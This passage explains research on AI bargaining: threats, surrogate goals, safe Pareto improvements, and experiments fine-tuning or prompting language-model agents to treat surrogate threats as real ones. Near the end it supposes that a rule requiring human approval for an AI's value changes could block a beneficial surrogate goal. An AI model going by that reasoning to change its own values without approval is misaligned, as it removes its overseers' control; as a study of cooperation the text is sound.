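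Making commitments conditional may not help either. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Neither can immediately check what the other has done, so both may commit before discovering that their demands are incompatible. Each could instead promise to withdraw its demand in that case. But an agent known to withdraw invites larger demands, so each may prefer to leave its commitment unconditional.

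Yudkowsky proposed that the players work down from what each considers fair. You first offer an outcome worth 100 to each player, then one worth 98 to you and 99 to the other player, then 96 and 98, and so on. The other player makes a similar series of offers from its own idea of fairness. The two series should eventually meet, at a small loss to both players, and neither gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness.

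DiGiovanni agrees that the procedure works if both players adopt it, but argues that one may refuse. Suppose an AI called Clippy expects its opponent, Friendly, to back down. Clippy may worry that the procedure would make conflict less harmful and so encourage Friendly to demand more. Friendly could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused to take part.

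DiGiovanni also doubts that agents who believe in logical control will outcompete those who don't. A policy of refusing benefits an agent if others can observe it and respond, and a causal decision theorist can get that benefit by committing in advance. Yudkowsky considered such precommitment "an expensive retreat to second-best". His agents are supposed to refuse even if they never foresaw the threat. Refusing helps them only if the threatener has already predicted it. Otherwise they lose 8, whereas giving in would have lost them 4.

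DiGiovanni still expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and objects mainly to confident arguments that they necessarily will. The objection seems right. An agent can choose to be a refuser, but whether refusing prevents threats depends on facts about the threatener that the agent may not control.

### Surrogate goals

If nobody can guarantee that threats won't occur, an alternative is to make them less harmful when carried out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed one way to do this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post.

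*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a businessman, Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Burning it would cost her the same, and Bob's agent is just as likely to give in. But if the agent refuses and Alice burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

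In the earlier game, the demand is 4, and carrying out the threat lowers the target's payoff by 8 and the threatener's by 1. Suppose the target's agent pays half the time.

| | Threatener gets | Target loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Original threat** | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 |
| **Surrogate threat** | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |

A surrogate goal therefore doesn't leave the threatener with less, as a commitment never to give in would. Bob also doesn't need to work out how strong Alice's position is, which he would have to do if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

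Both threats are worth 1.5 to the threatener, so it has no reason to switch to the surrogate one. The target can give it a reason by responding the same way to a surrogate threat that would lose the threatener slightly fewer points if carried out. If threatening to burn 0.9 points works as well as threatening a harmful act that loses the threatener 1 point, the surrogate threat is worth 1.55.

The harder condition is that the threatener must believe the agent cares about the surrogate goal as much as the original one. But the target would prefer its agent to ignore surrogate threats, because they do no real harm. A threatener who suspects that the agent will ignore surrogate threats will make the original threat instead.

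Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving surrogate goals to agents built on language models, using 101 scenarios that each paired a normal threat with an equally costly surrogate one. The first method prompts the model with instructions, and the second fine-tunes it on examples. In the third, the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the corresponding normal threat, and responds to the translation. Each of these steps has a separate context, so that the context for the response doesn't reveal that the original threat was harmless. The fourth method adds fine-tuning for the translation step.

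Fine-tuning and a three-step method were about equally good at making the model respond the same way to both kinds of threat, and both were much better than simple prompting. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, such as the model trying to stop people burning money when nobody had made a threat. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, now an old model. The results show that an agent can be made to respond in the right way, but the experiments didn't test whether a real threatener would believe that the agent would do so.

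### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. The agents therefore don't have to agree on what is fair or what would otherwise have happened.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average payoff of 3. But a driver who expects to dare while the other swerves expects a payoff of 5, and so will refuse the coin toss. If both drivers expect 5, no simple agreement to share the payoffs will satisfy them.

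Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by adding a third move for the second driver, "concede", which gives the first driver 8 and the second driver 0, whatever the first driver does. The second driver always does better by swerving, so it would never concede on its own. But conceding produces 8 points in total, whereas the other outcomes produce at most 6, and the drivers can share the extra points if they can make binding agreements.

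The players agree to play a "token" version of Chicken first, by writing "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper. The agreement specifies what they must then do in the real game.

| Tokens | What the drivers then do | Payoffs | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, swerve | Second concedes, first pays it 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve, dare | Second concedes, first pays it 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 |
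| Swerve, swerve | Second concedes, first pays it 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Dare, dare | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 | −9, −9 |

No driver does worse in any row than in ordinary Chicken. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the token game has the same strategic structure as the original. In both games, a driver should dare only if they are more than five-sixths sure that the other will swerve. The drivers should therefore play the token game as they would have played the original, and they should end up at least as well off.

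If the agreement removed all risk of a crash, a driver could reject it. Suppose the drivers replaced "dare, dare" with a harmless outcome worth 3 to each and left the other rows unchanged. Daring would then earn more than swerving if the other driver wrote "swerve", and as much as swerving if the other wrote "dare". Both drivers could therefore dare at no risk, and a driver who had expected 5 might get only 3.

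The method needs extra value from somewhere. In plain Chicken, the drivers' payoffs already total the maximum of 6 points in every outcome except the crash, so payments between the drivers can't make those outcomes better for both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the drivers could still do this by selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on the token outcome. With such contracts, safe Pareto improvements exist under very mild assumptions in almost any game where the total payoff isn't constant.

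### Why players might still refuse

Even if a safe Pareto improvement would benefit everyone, each player may have reasons not to accept it. DiGiovanni's research agenda identifies three risks. Other players who accept it may become more aggressive, because conflict has become less harmful. Some may refuse it and bargain harder against those who accept. Or the players may insist on different improvements, which recreates the original dispute.

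*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies these problems for players who submit programs that can read each other. Its solution is renegotiation, in which the programs bargain as they normally would but switch to a better outcome if they would otherwise end in conflict. Suppose one program demands half of a resource, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but when these clash, both switch to a fight without the device.

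Under certain assumptions, each player prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely to the others. One assumption is that players don't expect those who opt out to bargain harder against them. Another is that players choose their programs independently, though DiGiovanni thinks the result may hold without that assumption.

A player must also be able to check that taking part won't lead the other to demand more. DiGiovanni proposes that an agent's demands should be the same as if its counterpart had not taken part. A stricter condition requires them to be the same as if the agent had known in advance that its counterpart would refuse to take part. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known of the refusal in advance, meets the first condition and fails the second. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter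 condition is necessary.

Both conditions concern what an agent would have done in a situation that didn't arise, so checking them in a deterministic program raises the problem of logical counterfactuals again. Existing methods for enforcing agreements may not be enough. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system that, before running an operation requested by an AI agent, checks a proof that the operation obeys a contract. The system doesn't need a model of the agent's reasoning, but for that reason it doesn't obviously show what the agent would have demanded from a different opponent. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid the difficulty if a player hands all its bargaining to an agent with such a goal, since others would only need to verify that the goal had changed.

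A player that settles its demands before an agent with a surrogate goal takes over may demand too much, because it expects any threats to fall on something it doesn't care about. An agent that already has the surrogate goal does care about those threats, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. DiGiovanni therefore thinks that an agent may need to adopt the surrogate goal before deciding what to demand. An early commitment can also rule out a safe Pareto improvement. For example, a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available to approve one. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out plans for testing whether current AI models recommend commitments that would close off such options.
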